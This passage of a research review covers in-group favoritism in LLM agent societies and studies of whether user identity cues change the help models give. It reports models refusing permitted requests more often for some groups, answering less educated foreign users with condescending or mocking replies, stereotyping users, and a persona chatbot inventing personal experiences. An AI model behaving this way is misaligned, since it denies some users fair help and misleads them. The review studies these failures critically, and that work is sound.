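In the minimal-group experiments on models described above, an agent could not keep any points, a rule that Wang and colleagues stated explicitly. Such a test shows which group an agent favors but not what it would give up to favor that group. In October 2026, Chen ran an allocation task both with and without an option to keep points. The experiment also separated the effect of seeing a group label from the effect of having watched the groups behave.

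### Ten rounds, then single choices

Each of Chen's societies has eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society, so a general preference for one name should cancel out. The agents know each other only by codes such as A1 and A7.

For ten rounds, every agent divides ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. A log records each allocation and the groups of everyone involved. One entry might show that A7, who is Blue, gave 4 points to a Gold agent and 6 to A2, who is also Blue. After ten rounds, each agent has a history of about thirty entries.

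Chen then tests each agent with a series of single choices between an insider and an outsider. The agent makes each choice without any memory of the other test choices. Favoritism is the number of points the insider gets minus the number the outsider gets. Three of the conditions matter most:

| Condition | Log of the ten rounds | Group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Withheld | Hidden |
| Label only | Withheld | Shown |
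| Label and history | Shown | Shown |

The label effect, which Chen calls the cue effect, is favoritism in the label-only condition minus favoritism in the bare condition. The history effect is favoritism with both label and history minus favoritism with the label alone. Suppose an agent splits the points 5–5 in the bare condition, 8–2 with labels, and 9–1 with both labels and history. Its favoritism is 0, 6, and 8, so the label effect is 6 and the history effect is 2.

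In the costless version, all ten points go to the two peers, and the prompt states that the agent receives nothing either way. In the costly version, the agent can keep as many points as it likes. The points are fictional in both versions, so an agent that gives them away loses something only within the game.

### Labels matter less and history matters more

Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Here are five of them:

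| Points out of 10 | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| gpt-6-astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

When giving was free, gpt-5.6-terra gave the insider nearly everything because of a label, so history could add almost nothing. When it could keep points for itself, the label effect fell by three-quarters and the history effect became very large. Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had label effects above 3 points when giving was free. The effect shrank in all twelve when they could keep points, and the median among them fell from 6.6 points to 2.1. Eleven of the fifteen had history effects between about 3.5 and 8 points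 when they could keep points.

The history effect extends to strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers who had a group label but had not interacted with anyone. With gpt-4.1-mini, a history increased favoritism between these two by 3.49 points, almost as much as between familiar peers. The effect generally grew with more rounds, though with some models it appeared after very few. With gpt-5.6-terra, the effect had reached 7.4 points after two rounds.

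Favoritism often survived when Chen hid the labels but left the log in place. An agent could still look up A2 in its log and find that A2 was Blue. When Chen gave the same two candidates new codes, this favoritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, so the agents had been recognizing individuals rather than acting on a group bias that outlasted the labels.

### Does the label effect really collapse?

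Chen says the label effect collapses once an agent can keep points. Part of the drop occurs because an agent that keeps 4 points has only 6 to give. Even if it gave all 6 to the insider, the gap would be smaller than the 6.23 that gpt-4.1-mini showed when it could not keep points.

A smaller test on gpt-4.1-mini, in which Chen changed the prompt one phrase at a time, helps to separate the arithmetic from a real change. With the option to keep points, the model kept about 4 and had a label effect of about 2.6. If we assume that it treats the two peers equally when it sees no labels, we can work out what each received:

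| gpt-4.1-mini, label only | Kept | Insider | Outsider | Insider's share of points given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costless | 0 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 81% |
| Costly | 4 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 72% |

The gap in points fell by 58%, but the insider's share fell only from 81% to 72%. The insider still got about two and a half times as much as the outsider, although Chen writes that the model divided the remaining points almost evenly. The outsider was no better off than before, since nearly all the points the model kept would otherwise have gone to the insider.

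The label effect in the main comparison was lower, at 1.84. If the model kept 4 points there too, the insider's share was about 65%. So for this model, the lead over an even split shrank substantially but did not collapse, falling by somewhere between a third and a half.

The shares Chen reports are consistent with the costless figure. Where the label's effect was already too large for history to add to it, agents gave the insider 80% to 100% of the points based on the label alone. For the costly version, Chen reports that agents without a history kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, depending on the model. The label effect for gpt-5.6-terra might have fallen mainly because it kept more for itself, but that range is too wide to tell. Its gap of 2.25 would mean the insider received 67% of the points it gave away if it kept 3.4, and 100% if it kept 7.75.

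When gpt-4.1-mini couldn't keep any points, it gave all ten to one peer in 54% to 58% of cases, but it never did so when it could keep some. Chen suggests that choosing between two groups, with no points to keep, invites a model to act out its membership. But wording accounts for some of the change, because deleting the sentence "you receive nothing either way" cut these all-or-nothing splits to 25%, although the model still couldn't keep anything.

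A useful follow-up experiment would replace the option to keep points with an option to throw them away. If the label effect fell just as much, the cause would be having somewhere else to put the points, rather than having to give up one's own.

The history effect has the opposite problem, because history made agents more generous. With a history, most models kept at most 2.8 points. When agents give away more points, the gap between insider and outsider can grow even if the insider's share of those points stays the same. For gpt-5.6-terra, the label and history effects add up to 10 in both versions, so with a label and a history it gave the insider everything whether or not it could keep points. Some of its history effect of 7.75 must therefore come from giving away more points overall.

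For gpt-4.1-mini, the label and history effects in the costly version add up to 5.61 points. If the model kept between 0 and 2.8 points, the insider received between 78% and 89% of what it gave away, compared with about 65% from the label alone. So history increased this model's partiality, though by less than one would infer from the points alone. Chen attributes the tiny history effects in the costless version to a ceiling. That explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra well but gpt-4.1-mini poorly, because for that model history added only 0.4 of the 3.8 points still available.

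### Scripted histories

An agent that has watched its group favor itself might become attached to the group, or it might just copy what it has seen. To find out, Chen replaced the real log with invented ones:

- a polarized history, in which each group favors its own members
- an even-handed history, in which everyone splits the points 5–5
- a reversed history, in which the agent's own group favors the other group
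- a polarized history with two exceptions, in which the insider now up for a choice always gave the agent 0 to 2 points out of 10, while the outsider gave it 8 to 10

The agents then made a choice in which giving had a cost, with the labels hidden but the familiar codes visible. A negative number means the outsider got more.

| Favoritism, in points | Polarized | Even-handed | Reversed | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
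|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

If an agent had a fixed loyalty of *s* points and a tendency to copy that added or subtracted *n* points, its favoritism would be *s* + *n* after a polarized history and *s* − *n* after a reversed one. The average of the two is *s*, which is 0.5 points for gpt-4.1-mini and about zero for gpt-5.6-terra. Their values of *n* are 5.5 and 9.0 points, respectively. For all fifteen OpenAI models, *s* lies between −0.6 and 0.6. This is strong evidence against a large fixed loyalty, which should have persisted after the reversed history.

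It also answers the worry that models are reciting what they have read about Tajfel's experiments. The worry is reasonable because *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that gpt-oss-120B, with no persona, followed a wrong majority only when the prompt named the experiment. But an agent reciting Tajfel's result would favor its own group whatever the log contained, which Chen's agents did not do.

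However, Chen's conclusion that there is no group disposition goes a little too far. All fifteen OpenAI models slightly favored the insider after an even-handed history, by up to 1.6 points. More importantly, copying can't explain a label effect of about 2 points in agents that have seen no history. Agents seem to start with a modest lean toward their own group, and what they see can strengthen, cancel or reverse it. The lean could be an expectation about how groups behave, similar to the expected reciprocity in Yamagishi's account of people.

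"Conformity", Chen's word for the copying, probably covers several behaviors. When the log contained only the agent's own past choices, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models still favored the insider by 4.5 to 8.2 points. They may have been staying consistent with their earlier choices, or just continuing a pattern in the prompt. Agents may also repay individuals. Eleven of the 15 models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy insider, even though both groups were otherwise favoring their own. If one individual's record matters that much, some of the favoritism after an ordinary polarized history may also be repayment.

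Repayment alone doesn't explain the results, because the newcomers had not given anyone anything. A more direct test of copying would be to show an agent a reversed history and then have it choose between two labeled newcomers.

The four models that sided with the stingy insider were the smallest, including gpt-4.1-mini. But visible group labels can also sway larger models. With labels hidden, gpt-4.1 favored the generous outsider by 1.6 points and gpt-4o by 1.3. With labels shown, they favored the stingy insider by 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively.

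### An even start, and the limits of the experiment

In the live societies, gpt-6-astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it favored the insider by 5.6 points after a polarized script. It favored the insider by 5.0 points when shown only what others had done, and by 0.2 when shown only its own invented past. Its societies seem to have stayed even because every agent started by splitting evenly and then saw everyone else do the same. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly.

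Claude Opus 5.5 followed a reversed history, giving outsiders 3.2 points more, but barely followed a polarized one. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. If so, it would be worth finding out what produced that reluctance in Opus, because it did not stop the model from copying generosity toward outsiders.

The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. The costless label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across the four versions Chen wrote, and replacing "group" with "team" raised it to the maximum on two models. The history effect was unstable on smaller models. On gpt-4.1-mini, it fell from 3.77 to −0.10 when the prompt was in plain prose. Chen limits the strong claim about history to the nine stronger OpenAI models, where the effect stayed above 2 points in every version.

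Each result rests on only four to eight societies, although each contains many choices. The labels were also arbitrary, so the experiment can't show what would happen with religions or parties. A model might already have expectations about those groups from its training text before it sees any allocations. No human users took part either, and an assistant answering a Hindu user has no points to keep and usually no record of how Hindus and Christians have treated it.

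### Betrayal, repair and changing groups

Chen also added invented events to the agents' real histories. In one version, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. On 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent then gave much less even to uninvolved members of its group. It usually kept 8 or 9 points for itself rather than giving them to the other group. When Chen added a neutral third group and let agents pay 3 points to switch, at least 92% of the betrayed agents on each of 14 models paid to leave. On 13 models, no agent that hadn't been betrayed paid to leave.

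Four continuations tested what might repair the damage. The figures are for gpt-5.6-terra, fifteen quiet rounds after the betrayal ended:

| What happened after the betrayal | Favoritism toward the agent's own group |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The offenders apologized | 6.1 |
| The offenders returned the points | 6.9 |
| The rest of the group publicly reprimanded the offenders | 9.3 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models, measured by how strongly agents said they identified with their group. Chen expected this, because a reprimand shows what the group approves of. It also shows that the other members are on the agent's side, so it could work by improving those members' individual reputations. The strong models still gave the offenders almost nothing, whatever the offenders or the group had done.

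One of Chen's predictions was that agents would become more generous to the whole group after an insider won a prize and shared it, but they hardly changed how they treated other members. Chen concludes that a single act changes one person's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behavior. This explanation is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

Agents rarely took a free offer to change groups. None did on eight models, and at most 10% did on six others. In another test, Chen added a change of group to each agent's history, then had the agent choose between a stranger from its old group and one from its new group. Agents favored the stranger from the new group on 14 of the 15 models, by 9.8 points on gpt-5.6-terra. Yet agents on gpt-5.6-terra and two other models mostly still said they preferred their old group, so asking an agent where it belongs is a poor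 way to predict whom it will favor.

### When a label divides a team

Even a modest bias toward their own group can do damage if agents have to agree on something. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave teams of 9 to 25 agents a shared goal and no private rewards. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader. Each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two peers of its choice. The team succeeded if one candidate got at least 75% of the vote within 20 rounds. In the other game, they had to agree on which peers to remove, one at a time.

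The agents ran on three to five open models, and the prompt either hid or showed which model each agent ran on. Del Giudice and colleagues then looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt each other's votes. They scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match.

| Match between clusters and labels | Leader election | Removing peers |
|---|---|---|
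| No labels (compared with the true models) | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled, false labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The clusters followed false labels too, so agents weren't simply recognizing text by a model like themselves. Using color names as labels had the same effect. On average, labeled teams took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more text, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. On a set of difficult science questions, where the elected leader's answer counted as the team's answer, labeled teams were right about 10% less often than unlabeled ones.

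This doesn't contradict Chen, because agents gave up nothing of their own by backing a peer with the same label, although doing so hurt the team. The agents also interacted for many rounds, so the clusters combine the effect of the labels with any effect of earlier interactions.

The agents may not have been favoring anyone, either. A team that must choose one of twelve equally suitable leaders has little basis for choosing, and someone who shares its label is an obvious place to start. If every group starts there, the vote splits. Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding the labels from the agents and letting the software that manages them keep the records, which works under either explanation.

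### Learning to prefer a group

Experience can also create a bias in a model that belongs to no group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a consultant who fills jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose one of four applicants, from groups called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. The jobs fell into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

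Wu and colleagues measured how concentrated each group became in particular types of job. A group scores 0 if its members are spread evenly over all four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if they all do one type of job. The index averages these scores over groups and games. Random hiring gives 0.25 rather than 0 because 40 hires are too few to come out perfectly even. People scored 0.84, and the leading models of 2025 averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83.

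The groups got different jobs in different games, which suggests that the models weren't relying on associations with the invented names. A model might hire a Tufa doctor who succeeds, then keep hiring Tufa doctors. It would then get little evidence about how the other groups would do in that job, so nothing would correct its impression.

Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strictly than older and smaller ones. Models that scored better on a standard test of social stereotypes did worse here. That makes some sense if more capable models are better at repeating what has worked.

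The consultant belongs to none of the groups, so this isn't in-group favoritism. It isn't a poor strategy either, because everyone has a 90% chance of success and the expected number of good hires is 36 out of 40 no matter who gets which job. The sorting harms a Weki who wants to be a doctor, but the instructions asked only for successful hires. This may be why adding a reward for diversity to the goal worked best of the remedies tried, while telling models to be fair or appealing to their values worked less reliably.

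Wu and colleagues also made the groups differ, so that each was best at one type of job, with a 90% success rate, and worst at another, with 75%. After 40 rounds, the two models tested named the best group for a job only 26% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and they did no better after 80. But 40 rounds include only about ten jobs of each type, or two or three trials per group if the model divides them evenly. Even an ideal learner would struggle to tell 90% from 75% with so little data, so the models' failure to identify the best group is a less serious mistake than acting as though they already knew it.

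More information about applicants can help. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair color and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42. Models seem to rely less on group membership when they have another plausible explanation for someone's success.

### From one agent's bias to a divided population

Chen's even-handed societies and Wu and colleagues' job sorting both suggest that early events can settle how a group is treated. Caticha and colleagues studied this mathematically in October 2026, with 100 simple learning agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions. Each agent tracks how much it trusts every other agent. Its trust in a speaker rises when it agrees with the opinion it hears and falls when it disagrees. It also shifts its own opinions toward those of agents it trusts and away from those of agents it distrusts.

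Caticha and colleagues then gave each agent a meaningless label, A or B, and made some of the agents biased. Let *h* be how strongly a listener agrees with a message, negative if it disagrees. A biased listener reacts as if its agreement were *h* + *b* when the speaker shares its label and *h* − *b* otherwise. With *b* = 0.5, a listener who mildly disagrees with a speaker with the same label (*h* = −0.3) reacts as if it mildly agreed (0.2), so its trust in that speaker rises. If it mildly agrees with a speaker with the other label (*h* = 0.3), it reacts as if it disagreed (−0.2), and its trust in that speaker falls.

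The result depends on both the strength of the bias and how many agents have it:

- With little or no bias, the population splits into two hostile camps that have nothing to do with the labels.
- With a moderate bias in nearly every agent, the camps follow the labels, and A and B come to hold opposing opinions.
- With a strong bias in about half the agents, trust follows the labels but opinions don't.
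- With a common bias in favor of outsiders, agents distrust their own group and no stable camps form.

Testing one agent at a time could measure *b*, but it wouldn't show which of these states a population will reach. Even a population with no bias ends up divided, so finding two hostile camps among agents is not evidence that they favor their own group.

The link to language models is limited. Caticha and colleagues used gpt-5.6-luna to check their rules for updating opinions and trust. The model's opinions moved in the predicted direction in 95% of cases, and its trust did so in 86%. But they chose the bias *b* themselves rather than measuring it in a model, and the 100 agents in the simulation are not language models. They leave it to future experiments to test whether populations of language models reach the same four states.

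## 2024 to 2026: do some groups of users get worse help?

Chatbot users often reveal which groups they belong to by mentioning where they grew up, writing in a dialect or letting the product remember their name. In 2024, several research teams tested whether such user identity cues change the quality of the help. The models had no persona in these tests, so a gap between users is more likely to come from a general group preference, accommodation or stereotypes. It could also have a more mundane cause, such as a biography that distracts the model from the question.

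### Refusals and football teams

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied refusals by GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Each conversation opened with a simulated user introducing themselves, for example as Sarah, a Minnesota Vikings fan from the Midwest. The user then asked for something that the model sometimes refuses, such as how people cheat on tests. Li and colleagues sent more than 225,000 requests and had GPT-4o label the replies. A gentle change of subject also counted as a refusal.

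Some of the requests were for political arguments or proposals, and there the user's stated politics made a large difference:

| Share of requests refused | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a conservative position | 44% | 76% |
| Request for a liberal position | 68% | 40% |

Averaged over both rows, the model refused conservative users 56% of the time and liberal users 58%, so neither side got much less help overall. Refusals depended on whether the request fitted the user's politics, so they were a form of accommodation. The rates are high because Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model had refused for some simulated users but not others.

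GPT-3.5 also seemed to guess users' unstated politics from stereotypes and adjust its refusals to suit them. Li and colleagues compared the pattern of refusal rates across requests for each biography with the patterns for declared conservatives and declared liberals. By this measure, the model treated older users as more conservative than younger ones, men as more conservative than women, and white users as more conservative than Black users. It treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who lean Republican, much like declared conservatives. Across all National Football League teams, the measure had a correlation of 0.42 with fans' actual politics, which therefore account for less than a fifth of the variation.

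The evidence on requests for forbidden information, such as how to do something illegal, is weaker. GPT-3.5 refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups, and it refused Los Angeles Chargers fans 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans. But each group consisted of just five biographies, all written by ChatGPT in one batch. When Li and colleagues compared two batches for the same race, refusal rates for forbidden information differed significantly. A few details in five biographies could therefore explain the gap for women or Chargers fans. Chargers fans had the highest refusal rate for all three kinds of request, but all three results come from the same five biographies.

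It also isn't obvious which users these gaps hurt, because Li and colleagues point out that an answer the model should have withheld can hurt the user too.

### Science questions from a small village

Wrong answers are easier to judge, and *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested for them by putting short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions given to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Of the questions, 1,000 came from science exams and 817 were about common misconceptions.

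One test used an American pair of biographies and an Iranian pair. Within each pair, the user's education changed while the hobbies and other details stayed the same. These are the results on the science questions:

| Correct answers | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
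| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one. The same gap for the Iranian users was 25.5 points. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama did worse with every biography, and worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, so distraction seems a better explanation than prejudice for most of its drop.

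Nationality mattered much less for educated users. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Claude user biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students, it scored 91% to 93% on the science questions for Iranian users and about 95% for American and Chinese users.

Part of Claude's drop comes from refusals, which count as failures to answer correctly. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% with no biography. When a less educated Russian user asked which bombs release an unusually large share of their energy as heat, Claude suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead, although it answered "nuclear" with no biography. In another reply, it said the terminology seemed beyond the user's life experience in a small village. These replies fit a stereotype about what a user can understand or safely be told.

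Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of the replies they examined from Claude to less educated users, against less than 1% for educated users. In some of their examples, Claude may instead have taken on the user's identity and answered as someone with little schooling would. In one, it writes in dialect that its own schooling was mostly practical and that its expertise lies in car repair and whittling, which are the hobbies in the user's biography. The prompt was only the biography followed by the question, which makes such a mix-up easier.

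A real user would find the reply just as insulting, but the remedy would be different, because a sentence explaining that the biography describes the user might prevent such replies. The test is worth rerunning with that sentence added.

### The same request under another name

OpenAI tested a weaker cue, the user's first name, in a more realistic setting. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) report that ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats, often because its memory feature had stored it. They took the opening messages of real chats and generated new replies under first names associated with men or women and with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. The data included 1.1 million messages from paying subscribers, and the tests covered six OpenAI models and 66 common tasks.

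GPT-4o rated GPT-4o mini's replies on accuracy, clarity and several other qualities. It found no statistically significant differences by gender or race.

Eloundou and colleagues measured harmful stereotypes separately. They gave GPT-4o two replies to the same message without indicating which name had received which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and in which direction. The score is the rate of stereotyped pairs minus the rate of reversed pairs, which removes differences that arise by chance.

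For example, one user asked for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT interpreted as a field in either education or engineering. Suppose men get engineering projects 70% of the time and women 50% of the time. In a random pair of one man and one woman, the man gets engineering and the woman gets education 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the time, and the reverse happens 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time. The score is the difference, 20%, which is also the difference between 70% and 50%. If both got engineering half the time, the two rates would each be 25% and the score would be zero.

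On a random sample of chats, every model scored below 0.1% for gender. Scores were higher on open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, a late stage of post-training, scored roughly 3 to 12 times higher on the tasks compared.

These results are reassuring about names, but they don't contradict the results on biographies. A first name reveals little about someone's schooling, and every group in OpenAI's test sent identical messages, so the test can't detect harm that comes from how people write. GPT-4o mini's stereotype scores were about twice as high when the name came from memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions. GPT-4o, the judge, matched human ratings better for gender (a correlation of 0.86) than for comparisons between Hispanic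 and white names (0.34).

### Stating a group and sounding like a member

Most people don't state their demographics when they talk to a model, though their writing may suggest some of them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the effects of stating demographics and writing in a dialect. The study asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B to complete sentences from Wikipedia about politics, religion, race and gender. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked in sales. In others, the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English and included no biography.

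Qwen never refused. Gemma refused users who said they were Black 7.5 percentage points more often than users who said they were white. Almost all of its refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and very few cited a policy. Asking for more is fair when the prompt is half a sentence, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate differed by the user's stated race.

Refusals were much rarer with dialect, and Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect doesn't trigger safety training that reacts to identity words. The comparison doesn't support this, because the dialect versions also left out the biography. A control version in standard American English left it out too, and it had slightly fewer evasions than the one in African American English. Leaving out the biography probably reduced the refusals. Adding the same biography to the dialect prompts would show whether it did.

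The evidence on fluency covers many more models than the evidence on dialect. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) used real requests written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing. A model translated each request into English at different levels of skill, and 34 open models were given 5,000 of the translations. Another model rated the replies from 1 to 5, using a clean translation of the request to judge each reply against what the user had wanted.

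The models mostly didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes, but weak organization and vocabulary in a request led to weaker organization and vocabulary in the reply. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one of these aspects of fluency raised the quality of the reply by 0.04 to 0.14 points, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top on one aspect would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

This can be explained without a stereotype. One of the aspects was how well the request developed its ideas, so some poor requests may have given the model less to work with. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some meaning may also have been lost. Still, someone who asks for help because they struggle to write in English gets a worse draft than a fluent writer who needed less help.

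### Who gets refused in 2026

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent data on refusals. They built 2,700 user biographies by combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education. They placed these biographies before survey questions on subjects such as abortion, climate and immigration, which the models had to answer on a five-point scale.

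Five models refused at least 1% of the time on the first attempt:

| Refusals | All users | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | gap under 5 points | | |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | gap under 5 points | | |

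The first three refused conservative users most often. Several other models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Mistral Large, refused less than 1% of the time, so this behavior is limited to particular models.

Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as it refused conservatives, so the gap between liberals and conservatives seems to come from fewer refusals for liberals rather than more for conservatives. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least often, liberals more often, and conservatives most often.

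Race had no consistent effect across models. Llama 3.1 8B refused Indigenous users most often (43%) and white users less often than most other groups (27%). Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 5.5 both refused white users most often, at 12% and 22% respectively. The models would not differ this way if all three had learned the same ranking of races from similar training text. The subject of the question often mattered far more than the user's race. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, refused 72% of the time on abortion and 2.5% of the time on the war in Ukraine.

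Gemini's low refusal rate is a little misleading. 41% of its prompts produced no usable rating even after repeated attempts, mostly because it wrote an overview of the issue without choosing an answer. This happened with 47% of conservative users and 37% of liberal ones, so whether Gemini treats the two sides differently depends on whether an overview counts as a refusal.

Either a general preference for liberal users or accommodation could explain the gap in the first three models. If a model moves toward the user's politics, a conservative user pushes it toward answers that its post-training may have made it reluctant to give, and it could refuse instead. Only a general preference should also lead to worse treatment when a conservative asks for something unrelated to politics, such as a recipe or help with a spreadsheet.

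These refusals also differ from the ones Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. Declining to pick a number on abortion may be sensible restraint, but refusing to answer a science question is a failure to help. Unequal refusal rates are a problem in either case, because a policy of restraint should apply to everyone.

### When different help is worse help

Outright refusals of everyday requests appear to be rare. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave models 30 requests for career advice from each of eight identity groups, and the models answered every one. The replies averaged about 145 to 155 words for every group, but some groups got warmer language than others. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) also found no refusals when users asked for mental health support.

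The content of the support did change. The model mentioned the user's identity in 39 of 50 replies to LGBTQIA+ users, often as part of its explanation of the problem, while its references to a straight identity were brief. When a lesbian user wrote about loneliness, negative thoughts and a recent stay in hospital, the model gave her sexuality as part of the reason she felt that way. This may have been right, but she hadn't said so, and the model was relying on a stereotype about what troubles lesbian women. In another reply, it wrongly assumed that the user had come out as bisexual and made that the whole subject.

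Some tailoring is plainly good. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 adapted an answer for a young user by comparing showing documents at a border to showing a library card, which kept the facts in a form a child could follow. When users asked Qwen-3-Max whether the border between the US and Mexico was secure, it opened with facts about enforcement for a group whose average age was 39 and with geography for a group whose average age was 21. That difference is harder to justify, because young adults have just as much use for facts about enforcement.

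Eloundou and colleagues set out OpenAI's reasons for and against letting a user's name affect a chatbot's responses. A name doesn't reliably reveal a person's gender or race, which is a reason to ignore what it suggests about them. But some personalization may give users more of what they want, and using a stored name to fill in a form is uncontroversial. They treated differences in quality and harmful stereotypes as the most serious problems, and studied other differences without assuming that they were wrong. OpenAI's usage policies at the time also banned some high-stakes automated decisions that affect people's safety, rights or well-being. That rule protects the people being judged by a system, but it offers little guidance on how well a chatbot should help the person using it.

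To judge whether a model should change its answer because of a cue about the user, we can ask whether the cue gives a reason that concerns this user's request. A statistical association with the user's group is usually too weak a reason. For instance, someone who discloses an eating disorder should get a more careful answer about dieting. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) crosses that kind of vulnerability with body size, gender and race, which makes it possible to check whether a model's caution depends on the medical risk or on something else.

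Counting differences isn't enough to apply this test. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) measured the share of questions on which Llama 3 and Qwen 3 gave significantly different answers to different groups. Both models were highly sensitive to ethnicity and gender in every area tested, including medical advice and eligibility for government benefits. They were particularly sensitive to age, religion, region of birth and region of residence. The same score could reflect good advice in one case and discrimination in another, because age and residence can properly affect which benefits someone may claim, but religion rarely can.

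### An assistant that resembles the user

None of these tests changed the assistant's own identity, but developers have a commercial reason to change it. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* reports a trial in which people felt closer to a chatbot with a persona like their own. Participants talked to GPT-4o about a work or career worry. For one group, GPT-4o took on a persona with a similar worry and a matching life story. For another, it made brief, generic remarks about itself, and for the third it did neither. The 170 people left after exclusions rated the conversation from 1 to 7.

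| Average rating | Similar persona | Generic remarks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Relevant to me" | 5.75 | 4.24 | 4.19 |
| Felt a bond with the agent | 4.26 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Engaging | 5.56 | 4.92 | 4.57 |
| Would continue talking in future | 4.82 | 4.03 | 4.15 |

Five of the six measures of rapport were significantly higher with the similar persona than with the plain chatbot. Of the seven measures of user experience, only engagement was significantly higher after correction for multiple tests. The chatbot's generic remarks about itself had little effect, so chattiness alone doesn't explain the result.

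Shared group membership may not explain it either. Participants picked their own persona, and people tend to like what they have chosen. The persona also had a detailed story about overcoming the same problem, which gave it more useful things to say. "In-group" here meant a shared concern and background rather than a shared religion or party. For example, one persona was a computer science graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. A fairer comparison would assign everyone an equally detailed persona with the same worry and vary only whether the persona belonged to the user's group.

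The similar persona also affected what users revealed. Users disclosed something personal after 62% of its personal disclosures, compared with 25% of its other messages. With generic remarks, the rates hardly differed (43% and 45%). The persona's disclosures were fictional. In one reply, it claimed to have won a promotion by making its work more visible to senior managers. The researchers warn that such invented experiences could create undue trust, particularly in medical or mental health settings.

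If every user got an assistant with a matching persona, in-group favoritism toward users might not produce unequal help, because every user would be an insider. But some of the people users ask about would be outsiders. For example, a manager might ask an assistant with a persona of the manager's own religion to compare two job applicants, only one of whom shares that religion. The tests of users described here don't cover that case, because they gave the assistant either no group or one chosen to suit the user.

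## 2026: do answers about politics and war follow the user's group?

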